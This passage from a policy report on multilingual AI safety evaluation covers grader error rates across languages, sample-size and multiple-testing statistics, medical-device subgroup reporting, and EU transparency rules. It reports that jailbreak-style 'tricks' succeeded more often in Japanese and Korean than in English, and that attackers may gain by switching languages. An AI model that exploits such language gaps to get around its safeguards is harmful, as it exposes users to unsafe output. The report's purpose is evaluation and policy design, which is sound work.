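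In Japanese, the grader missed 59 of the 111 answers that people found unacceptable. The Japanese team published a full comparison for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the grader | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable answers the grader missed | 40 | 19 |
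| Acceptable answers the grader rejected | 0 | 0 |

The grader missed almost two thirds of Model 2's unacceptable answers. Because unacceptable answers were rare, the grader and the people still disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 5% of cases. If a rule allowed up to 5% of answers to be unacceptable, Model 2 would pass by the grader's ratings but fail by the people's.

A grader that makes different mistakes in different languages can also create a false gap. The rate it reports depends on how many unsafe answers it catches and how many safe ones it wrongly rejects:

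measured rate = (share of unsafe answers caught × true rate) + (share of safe answers rejected × (1 − true rate))

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are unsafe in each of three languages. In English, the grader flags 90% of the unsafe answers and none of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 4.5%. In Japanese, it flags only half of the unsafe answers and none of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 2.5%. In Telugu, it flags 90% of the unsafe answers but also 4% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 8.3%. The model would appear more than three times as unsafe in Telugu as in Japanese, although it is equally safe in both.

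The institutes' next joint test, in July 2025, covered agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, compared two automated graders with people in nine languages. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

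Swahili was among the languages with the least disagreement in the earlier test. An automated grader that works for ordinary questions in a language may therefore fail on more complicated tasks. The earlier test may also have understated disagreement, because the people grading could see the automated verdict and may have been inclined to accept it.

Some evaluators translate answers into English before grading them. This helps if the grader is weak in the original language, but *Minionese* (2026) warns that translation into English also becomes less reliable for languages with very little digital text.

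Human grading is not a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. A French and an English annotator reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The Cantonese and Telugu results each depended on one annotator. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists the lack of detailed, standard grading rules among its limitations.

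More than 80% of the differences in verdict between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. The rest could still account for a gap of a few points. Evaluators could reduce these remaining differences by having graders in every language mark the same set of answers before the main grading begins, without seeing the automated verdicts. At least two people should then grade each answer independently.

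### What the joint test found

Human graders judged 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable on average. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model is which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English and stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. The last column below shows how often the automated grader and the human graders disagreed.

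| Language | Main result | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Tricks worked on one model 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English | 18.9 |
| Telugu | Inconsistent safety and many irrelevant answers | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | About two thirds of answers to tricks were acceptable for both models | 10.6 |
| Farsi | Of 496 answers, 21 were unacceptable only in Farsi and 6 in both Farsi and English | 8.9 |
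| French | Average within about 1 point of English | 8.3 |
| Korean | 98 tricks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English | 6.7 |
| Cantonese | About as safe as English, on a partial set | 5 or less |
| Malay | Generally weaker safeguards than in English | 5 or less |
| Swahili | The two models differed by up to 31 points on one type of harm | 5 or less |
| English | On privacy, 8 and 14 points below the best other language | 5 or less |

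The last column includes more than mistakes about safety. In French, the grader disagreed with people only 3% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, but more often about whether it counted as a refusal.

The French average also combines opposite results. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of privacy prompts, but 8 to 10 points worse on tricks. Tricks were the weakest category overall, especially outside English. An attacker might therefore succeed more often by switching from English, even though a user asking ordinary questions in French would notice little difference.

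### How many prompts are enough

Even with perfect prompts and graders, a rate from a small sample is uncertain. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small Llama model with 75 prompts in each language and found no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in five other languages, which is fairly good evidence of a gap. But its most striking figure, a 24% unsafe rate on one group of Yoruba prompts, is based on six answers out of 25. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 43%, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers.

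The number of prompts needed depends mainly on the size of the gap an evaluator wants to detect. The usual formula for each language is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true unsafe response rates in the two languages. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, which is called its power. For rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives 585 prompts and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so about 590 is a sensible target.

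| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per language |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | About 140 |
| 2% and 5% | About 590 |
| 2% and 3% | About 3,800 |

The 699 prompts in the joint test would be enough to tell a 2% rate from a 5% rate overall, but the 100 on violent crime would not. On a set of 48 privacy prompts, the automated grader found 91.7% of one model's answers acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

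Using the same prompts in both languages can reduce the number needed, because only prompts with different results provide evidence of a gap. Suppose 1% of prompts fail in both languages, 1% only in English and 4% only in Pashto. The failure rates are then 2% in English and 5% in Pashto, and about 430 prompts would be enough to tell them apart. The Korean result comes from this kind of comparison. In it, 127 tricks worked in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If language made no difference, they should have split about evenly.

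An evaluator who finds no unsafe answers in 300 prompts can say with 95% confidence only that the true unsafe response rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate below 1% would still allow up to 10,000 unsafe answers in a million similar requests.

Answers to repeated or reworded prompts provide less information than the same number of independent answers. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 English prompts into more than 216,000, but variations of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. For example, ten answers to each of 59 prompts make 590 answers. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 590 provide only as much information as about 107 independent answers (590 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

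### False alarms in 24 languages

Testing many languages makes false alarms more likely. Suppose that a regulator checks each of the EU's 24 official languages against a fixed limit, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each. Even if the model is exactly at the limit in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.21% for each language. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less but makes real problems harder to detect. To tell a 2% rate from a 5% rate with the same power, the evaluator would need about 1,150 prompts per language instead of 590.

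The Holm method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection, and it never finds fewer problems. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, compares the strongest with 5% ÷ 24, the next with 5% ÷ 23, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the languages it flags. It uses the same sorted list and flags every result up to and including the last one that is below its rank × 5% ÷ 24.

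Suppose three languages have p-values of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%, and the others are all above 10%. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real problem.) Bonferroni and Holm flag only the first language, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore better for choosing which languages to investigate, but one of the stricter methods should be used to decide on a penalty.

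These corrections can change how one reads the joint test. Tricks worked on the second model in 33% of Japanese prompts and 23% of English ones. If one treats the two sets of 251 prompts as independent, the p-value is about 1.3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold but above the 0.56% Bonferroni threshold for the exercise's nine comparisons with English. The first model's much larger gap, 63.7% against 26.3%, easily meets the stricter threshold.

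A regulator could also retest any flagged language with new prompts. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row is 0.25% for any one language, and about 6% for at least one of the 24. Most languages would need only one test. However, a real problem would have to show up in both tests, so the second should be larger to reduce the chance of missing it.

### The hours of human grading

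Suppose two people grade each answer and each takes three minutes. Grading the answers to 590 prompts would then take 59 hours per language, or 1,416 hours for 24 languages. For 1,150 prompts, it would take 115 hours per language, or 2,760 hours for all 24. These figures cover one version of one model and leave out translation, training the graders and settling disagreements.

Automated graders can save some of this time if people check a sample of their verdicts. In the Japanese test, the grader passed 359 of Model 1's 400 answers, but people found 40 of those unacceptable. If people had read only the 41 answers it rejected and a random 100 of those it passed, they would have read 141 answers instead of 400 and expected to find about 11 unacceptable answers among the 100. Scaling up from that sample gives an overall rate of unacceptable answers of about 20% (roughly 16% to 27%), which is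 much more accurate than the grader's own figure of 10%.

The checks would have to be repeated for each model and language. In Japanese, 11% of the Model 1 answers that the grader passed were unacceptable, compared with 5% for Model 2, so a correction based on one model would be wrong for the other.

### Which languages evaluators can compare now

AI safety can already be measured comparably in English, French, Japanese, Korean and Mandarin, provided that people check the grading. The joint test produced usable translations in these languages, and its partners had native speakers to grade the answers. Comparable measurement is probably also feasible in other widely written languages, such as Spanish and German, though the joint test didn't include them.

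Evaluators could also measure safety in Malay, Farsi, Hindi and Swahili, but people would have to grade a larger share of the answers. For Telugu and Cantonese, the joint test mostly showed that the two models could not reliably reply in the language. Newer models may do better, so evaluators should check whether a model can reliably reply in a language before they measure its safety in that language.

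The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* rates 15 of 58 African languages as fully ready for safety work, including Hausa, Amharic, Zulu and Swahili. It rates another 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging. The ratings depend on the amount of digital text, how well models perform, the number of speakers and whether their countries have an AI policy. They don't cover the accuracy of automated graders, and Swahili was among the languages in which graders were least reliable in the test of agents.

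*AfriGuard* could help with part of that problem. Azime and colleagues had people review translated answers as well as prompts in its ten African languages. An evaluator could use these answers to measure how often a grader wrongly rejects a safe one. But these answers are all meant to be safe, so somebody would still have to collect harmful answers in each language to measure how many the grader misses.

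In most of the remaining languages, evaluators can look for garbled text, replies in the wrong language and obviously dangerous advice. A few dozen prompts and one fluent speaker would be enough to find a severe failure, but not to determine whether the model is safer in Fon than in French.

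## How medical regulators require results by patient group

A developer that has measured safety in each language can still keep the results to itself. Makers of medical devices in the United States are similarly free not to publish results by patient group. The FDA has advised them to report results separately for women and men since 2014, and by age, race and ethnicity since 2017, but most public summaries of AI devices still contain no such results. European law is binding, but it does not specify which groups a maker must report on.

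### Advice and law in the United States

The FDA's *Evaluation of Sex-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2025) reissues the agency's 2014 advice. The agency recommends enrolling women and men in roughly the proportions in which they have the disease, analysing the results for each sex, and including them in the public summary and the label. In one of its examples, a study of a heart pump, 18% of the women had a stroke, compared with 6% of the men.

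An average can also hide a larger benefit in one group. Some implanted defibrillators coordinate the heartbeat as well as correcting dangerous rhythms. In one study, the extra function reduced deaths and heart failure events by 77% in women and 42% in men. Sex may not have caused this difference, though. An electrical fault that makes patients more likely to benefit was present in 87% of the women and 65% of the men, so a doctor might do better to look for the fault than to go by the patient's sex. Similarly, when an AI system's safety performance differs between languages, the language itself may not be the cause.

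The FDA's *Evaluation and Reporting of Age-, Race-, and Ethnicity-Specific Data* (2017) extended the agency's advice to more groups. It suggests narrow age bands, such as 65 to 74 and 75 to 84, because grouping everyone over 65 together can hide a problem among the oldest. If a device is expected to work differently in some group, the maker should recruit enough people from that group to find out.

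Both documents apply only to devices whose applications include clinical information. The FDA also accepts that makers of diagnostic tests often use leftover blood or tissue samples with the patients' details removed, so nobody can calculate results by sex or race.

Congress had prompted the 2017 document with a 2012 law that required the FDA to plan how to improve subgroup data in public summaries and labels, including how labels should deal with missing data. This requirement applied to the agency, not to manufacturers. The FDA responded with nonbinding guidance.

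Congress went further in December 2022, when it required diversity action plans for the main trials of new drugs and for certain device studies. These plans set out a company's enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, as RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* explains. But the requirement only covers trials that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and the FDA has never published it.

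The FDA published draft guidance in June 2024 and had until 26 June 2025 to finish it, according to AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials*. In January 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to end diversity programmes, the FDA took the draft off its website. It restored the draft the next month under a court order. *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), by DecenTrialz, a company that recruits patients for trials, describes the result as a pause, not a repeal. The law still stands, but the FDA cannot penalise a company for having no plan.

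In December 2025, the FDA finalised a different document on trial participation. *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Clinical Trial Participation* (Miller and Yang, 2026) describes it as an update of the agency's expectations for enrolment and trial design. The document doesn't require a diversity action plan. If the 2022 law took effect, it would govern whom a company tries to enrol, so a company could meet every goal without publishing how well its device worked in each group.

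The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices is closer to what a rule on languages would need. The agency recommends that makers submit performance results for relevant subgroups and describe them on the label. One possible format it suggests is a "model card", a short standard summary of how a model was built and tested. The FDA has made finalizing the guidance a priority, but the final version will be advisory, like the others.

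### Binding duties in Europe

The EU's binding 2017 regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests require makers to name the patients for whom they intend each product. A maker that runs a clinical study must explain in its study plan how well the participants represent those patients. Where relevant, the maker of a diagnostic test must also state which values to expect in healthy people and in people with the condition. But neither regulation lists groups, such as men, women or ethnic minorities, for which every maker must publish separate results.

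The duty to publish is also limited. Makers must provide a public summary of their clinical evidence only for implants, devices in the highest risk class, and diagnostic tests in the two highest classes. Most AI software for reading scans is in a lower class.

The EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to report, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant to be used on. This requirement will cover many AI medical devices but does not apply to them yet.

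| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on sex (2014, reissued 2025) | Advisory | Enrolment, analysis and reporting by sex |
| FDA guidance on age, race and ethnicity (2017) | Advisory | The same for these groups |
| US law on diversity action plans (2022) | Binding once final guidance exists; not in force | Enrolment goals |
| FDA draft on AI devices (2025) | Draft, and advisory once final | Results by subgroup in applications and labels |
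| EU regulations on devices and diagnostics (2017) | Binding | Intended patients and how well a study represents them |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, but not yet for medical devices | Results for specific groups, where appropriate |

### What the public summaries contain

When the FDA authorises a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. Researchers have read these summaries for hundreds of AI devices, most of which analyse medical scans. Their counts of how many summaries cover patient groups differ widely, partly because some researchers looked for a description of the people tested and others looked for separate results for each group.

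The most quoted figure comes from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed the summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 25 summaries (3.6%) stated the race or ethnicity of the people the maker had tested the device on or intended it for. Age appeared in 134 (19.4%), and 153 (22.1%) included some demographic information.

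These figures describe the patients, not the device's performance. A summary could report that 15% of participants were Black, and so count towards the 3.6%, without showing whether the device missed more tumours in Black patients. Separate results are rarer. Among 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, only 60 (8.7%) had a summary that reported performance separately for any patient group. Of these, 49 did so by sex, 37 by age and 17 (2.5% of all 691) by race or ethnicity.

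The share of devices with information on sex subgroups also depends on which devices are counted. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 of them, and 145 of those studies (28.7%) had information on sex subgroups, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. That is 16% of all 903 devices. For almost a quarter of the devices, the maker stated that it had done no clinical performance study.

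Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined a public registry of clinical trials instead of the results in the summaries. They followed links from FDA pages to the registry for all 1,357 AI devices authorised up to December 2025 and found a registered trial for only 34. Nine of the 34 trials (27%) reported any subgroup analysis, including five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity.

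None of the trials reported results by language. They often excluded people who did not speak English, particularly in neurology, where a test may depend on following spoken instructions. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients could therefore buy a device without knowing whether its maker had tested it on any Spanish speakers.

Nine trials amount to 0.7% of the 1,357 devices, but this figure doesn't measure how many makers have analysed their results by group, because makers often test scan-reading software on stored images, and such tests may never appear in a trial registry. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not count unpublished tests or access some FDA pages. Their study is better evidence of how few devices go through a registered trial than of how many summaries contain subgroup results.

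| Devices | Information counted | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| 692, authorised 1995–2023 | Race or ethnicity of tested or intended patients | 25 (3.6%) |
| 691, cleared up to July 2023 | Separate results for any patient group | 60 (8.7%) |
| 691, cleared up to July 2023 | Separate results by race or ethnicity | 17 (2.5%) |
| 168, authorised in 2024 | Race or ethnicity in the summary | 26 (15.5%) |
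| 1,357, authorised up to December 2025 | Any subgroup analysis in a registered trial | 9 (0.7%) |

Reporting has improved. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), the source of the 2024 figures, also found that 73 of the 168 summaries (43.5%) reported the patients' sex. Separate results by group became more common, appearing in the summaries of 2.5% of AI devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 to mid-2023.

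In January 2021, the FDA published an action plan for AI devices that addressed bias. The timing suggests that the agency's advice may have had some effect, although public concern about biased algorithms was growing in the same years. About four out of five makers in the later period still published no separate results by patient group.

Many summaries omit even the overall results. In 2024, only 49 of the 168 gave both sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the device correctly flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears), so for most of these devices a doctor could not compare results for women and men.

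### Why reporting stayed thin

The simplest explanation is that makers received the same authorisation to sell their devices whether or not they reported results by group. Publishing a weakness could reduce a company's sales, and a company that tested many groups would look worse than a competitor that tested none.

The usual route to the American market adds to the problem. Of the 1,016 AI devices reviewed in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), about 96.5% came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares its device with a similar product already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route doesn't require a new study that follows patients forward in time. If nobody analysed the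 older device's results by race, the comparison gives the new device's maker little reason to do so.

The older device may not use AI. Makers of the AI devices cleared by this route in 2024 based their applications on 141 older products, and 50 of these were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Conventional software can have weaknesses, but it cannot have learned them from unrepresentative training images. Similarity to such a product is therefore weak evidence of how the new device performs on groups that were scarce in its training data.

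A small study is a more defensible reason not to report results by patient group. Among summaries of AI devices that gave the number of participants, the median was 300. Suppose that half of them have the disease and that 12% of those, or 18 people, are Black. If the device detects the disease in 16 of the 18, its sensitivity in Black patients is 89%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 97%. The device could be excellent for Black patients, or it could miss a third of cases. Publishing the result would still be honest, but it would not help doctors much.

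The heart pump study is a real example of the same difficulty. It included only 44 women and 150 men, and its stroke rates correspond to strokes in about eight women and nine men. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between women's and men's stroke rates runs from almost zero to 24 percentage points, so the risk could have been far higher for women or only very slightly higher.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also blame financial incentives. They argue that investors reward a young company for getting its device cleared and insurers pay for cleared devices without asking for evidence of better health. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much each cause contributes. They also did not compare AI devices with others, so the problem may be common to medical devices in general.

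American drug regulation offers a rough test of whether a binding rule would work better. An official audit in 1992 found that fewer than half of drug studies analysed results by sex. Since 1998, the FDA has required applications for new drugs to present results by sex, age and race. A second audit, in 2001, found that about 30% of the study documents examined did not report outcomes by sex, according to the FDA's guidance on devices.

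Reporting was therefore more common after the rule, and far more common than it later was for AI devices. The comparison with AI devices is imperfect, because the two audits examined different documents and drug trials are usually much larger than device studies. Even with a binding rule, a substantial share of documents lacked the results, so the regulator also has to check for them and return incomplete applications.

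### Whether anyone acts on the results

Subgroup results have sometimes led to action. After seeing the stroke rates for the heart pump, the FDA's advisers recommended a follow-up study that would record both sex and body size, since women's smaller bodies might explain the difference. In most studies of hip implants with metal balls and sockets, women appeared to need repeat surgery more often than men three to five years after the original operation. The FDA advised surgeons that women might need closer follow-up.

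In both cases, experts acted on the information without waiting for patients or hospitals to find it in a label. The FDA could have used the results even if they weren't public, but publication allowed surgeons and researchers to check the FDA's reasoning.

Hospitals that buy AI tools do not always check them for bias or accuracy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a survey in which 51.4% of hospitals had no procedure for assessing bias in AI tools and 47.4% did not assess accuracy. In another survey, 56.9% of hospitals that had adopted AI checked it for bias. Neither survey shows how many hospitals rejected a product because of what they found.

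Some hospitals have bought AI tools that performed poorly overall. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Hospitals that adopted such a tool without good evidence of its overall accuracy probably were not comparing its accuracy between patient groups.

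European buyers also have little to compare. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a review of 100 AI products certified for sale in Europe, only 36 of which had peer-reviewed evidence of performance. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products on how fully it described their purpose, development, testing and limits. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. All 14 makers described their product's inputs and outputs, but only five disclosed where their training data came from.

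There is no good evidence yet that publishing results by patient group leads makers to improve AI devices or hospitals to choose better ones. That may be because disclosure doesn't work, or because there has been so little of it. If only one of five competing products has results by race, a hospital cannot compare how well the five work for patients of each race. A fair test would require comparable results from nearly all makers in a market, followed by a study of what hospitals bought.

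### What a rule on languages could do differently

A rule on languages should require results, not just a list of the languages tested. Reporting only that a model was tested in 30 languages is like reporting only that 15% of trial participants were Black, because both leave out the results for each group. A Pashto speaker couldn't tell from the first report how safe the model is in Pashto, or even whether Pashto was tested. For each language, the developer should publish the unsafe response rate, the over-refusal rate, the number of prompts and the margin of error.

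Developers should also have to show which results are missing. Suppose a rule covers 40 languages and a developer has results for 12. A table of only those 12 would look complete, so the rule should require all 40 rows, with the other 28 marked "not tested". An aid organisation could then see at once if Pashto was one of the 28. Developers would also have less to gain from not testing, because one with no result could no longer appear as safe as one with a good result.

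AI developers have less excuse for small samples than device makers do. Recruiting another 100 patients with a rare disease can take years, whereas a tester can send a chatbot another 100 prompts in minutes, although writing the prompts and grading the answers still take skilled people. Testers also know the language of every prompt, except for some that mix languages, but device makers may not know which patient group an anonymous blood sample came from.

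Developers should not reuse an old model's results for a new one. Device makers can often rely on an earlier product, but newer chatbots have sometimes given unsafe answers more often than older ones. A developer could save money by reusing the old prompts, as long as it runs them on the new model and has the new answers graded. For small updates, a regulator might accept a shorter test in the languages where the previous version did worst.

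The law itself should set the start date. Congress made diversity action plans depend on a document that the FDA had to write, so the duty has not taken effect, even though no one has repealed it. A legislature could instead set a date and a simple default table, and let the regulator replace the table later. This would also protect the rule from some political changes. Decisions about which languages deserve attention can be as political as decisions about sex and gender data. Citeline's *FDA Scrubs ‘Gender’ From Final Guidance On Sex-Specific Data* reports that the FDA removed every reference to gender from the draft when it reissued its guidance on sex-specific data.

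The rule would also need a consequence for an incomplete table. Where a regulator reviews models before release, it could refuse to start the review until every row contains a result or a statement that there is none. Where there is no such review, it could fine the developer for each missing row. A regulator could easily see whether a row is missing. To check that a result is correct, it would have to repeat part of the test, which it could do for a few languages chosen at random.

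Finally, developers should publish their tables in a common format. Loganathan and colleagues needed six people to extract basic facts from the FDA's documents on AI devices, and reviewers of nearly the same devices have reached different totals because each had to decide what counted as demographic information. If developers used the same file format and definitions, an aid worker could sort chatbots by their results in Pashto without reading their system cards.

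## Publishing AI and platform results by language

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, already requires large social media companies to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in it. This duty closely resembles one that a legislature might place on AI developers, although removing posts is a different task from answering questions. In the first reports in a common format, published in February 2026, only about half of the biggest social networks gave accuracy figures by language.

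### What the Digital Services Act requires

The duty applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, requires them to publish a report at least every six months. For each official language that applies to its service, a platform must state how many people moderate content, including those who handle notices about illegal posts and complaints about removals. It must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support, and publish indicators of the accuracy of its automated moderation in each official language.

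Unlike accuracy, staff numbers measure effort rather than results. For example, an AI developer could easily report how many Pashto speakers had rated its model's answers, but that number would not show whether the model is safe in Pashto.

Platforms used to choose their own formats, which made their reports hard to compare. Since July 2025, they have had to use templates that a computer can read. The templates ask for three measures of automated moderation, overall and in each of the 24 official languages:

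accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions

precision = violating posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged

recall = violating posts flagged ÷ all violating posts

Recall is the share of harmful material that the system catches, so low recall in Maltese would mean that Maltese speakers see more of that material. Low precision would mean that the system often flags their harmless posts, much as an overcautious chatbot refuses harmless requests.

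### The first reports in a common format

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight social networks for the second half of 2025. The table shows which networks broke down their accuracy figures by language, and what they reported overall.

| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy figures | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
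|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 languages | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Instagram | All 24 languages | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| Snapchat | By country | 84.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | By country | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |
| Pinterest | None | 92.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 |

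Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was the only company to cover every official language. LinkedIn may not have reported by language, because Trujillo and colleagues also describe its figures as broken down by country. The platforms still complied much better than makers of AI medical devices. Fewer than one in ten of those devices had public summaries with separate results for any patient group. The platforms are few, rich and closely watched, so the legal duty may not explain the whole difference.

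Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content, and that some content has no language. This is reasonable for photographs without words, but figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A figure for Belgium, for example, combines posts in Dutch, French and German. If moderation failed only in German, which few Belgians speak, the Belgian average would hardly change.

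A high accuracy figure can mislead when violations are rare. Facebook reported overall accuracy of 100% even though its system missed almost half of the violating content. Suppose 50 of a million posts break the rules, and the system flags 26 of them and one harmless post. Its recall is 52% and its precision 96%, but it has made only 25 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy rounds to 100%.

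YouTube's figures are stranger, because a recall of 0.15% means that its system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. If YouTube calculated all three figures from the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and a system that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube reported recall of almost 100% for advertisements, so it may have defined the measure differently for users' videos and comments. Readers could have checked this if YouTube had also published the number of items behind each percentage.

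### Counting moderators

The staffing figures can show very large differences between languages. In its first report under the Act, in November 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German and one each for Polish and Latvian. A single Polish moderator, however skilled, cannot cover nights and holidays, so Polish users could learn something useful from even this crude measure of effort.

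Later reports show how hard such numbers are to interpret. Companies may count a moderator once for each language they speak. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% work exclusively in English. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers moderate content from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

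User numbers, which platforms must report by country, have similar faults. YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google said it might have overcounted because it has limited ability to track people across devices, even though its figures covered signed-in users. A regulator that wanted to choose languages by number of users would therefore have to define a user precisely and check the companies' counts.

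### Whether the common format helped

The European Commission welcomed the new format for transparency reports as a way to compare platforms easily (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). It also expected researchers to check the reports against a public database where platforms record individual moderation decisions.

Trujillo and colleagues made these checks and found large mismatches. LinkedIn reported about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, but the database contained only 150,000. For user content on YouTube, the figures were about 30 million and 170,000. The two sources should describe the same activity, but the researchers suspect that separate teams within a company prepare them.

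Some mistakes were simpler, such as TikTok's staffing file using country codes instead of language codes for seven of the 24 languages (for example, "ie" for Ireland instead of "ga" for Irish). Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every file before publication. This would catch wrong codes and missing rows, but not a company's misunderstanding of what "automated" means, so they also want clearer definitions.

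Reporting rules should also cover corrections. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) appeared on 1 April, about a month after the first version, which Snap left online. A developer that corrects its safety results should also keep the original results online, because an aid organisation may have chosen a chatbot based on them.

Trujillo and colleagues studied the quality of the data, not its effects, so their work can't show whether a weak result in Estonian led a platform to hire Estonian moderators. It does show that researchers used the common format to find errors within months. This would have taken longer with reports in eight different layouts.

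### What AI law requires

The DSA's language duties don't yet apply to the main chatbots. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists reports up to August 2026 from social networks, shops and search engines, among others, but none from a stand-alone chatbot.

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 13 requires the provider to report performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate.

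None of these articles mentions results by language. A regulator could still argue that a triage system for Brussels hospitals needs test data in both French and Dutch, because both languages are part of its setting. The regulator could also treat Dutch speakers as one of the groups in Article 13. But the words "where appropriate" let a provider disagree, and the instructions go to the hospital, not the public.

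These duties were to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, but the model behind it comes under separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, including by simulating attacks. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers. These rules don't require tests or results in any particular language either.

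Developers can follow a code of practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under this code, developers of the most capable models send a detailed safety report to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish a summary only if it would help assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office could therefore ask for results by language, but the public might never see them.

Members of the US Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. These provisions do not deal specifically with language. A regulator that designed the evaluations could still run some of them in Spanish or Yoruba, and would have good reason to, because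 attackers can choose which language they use.

### The New Delhi commitments

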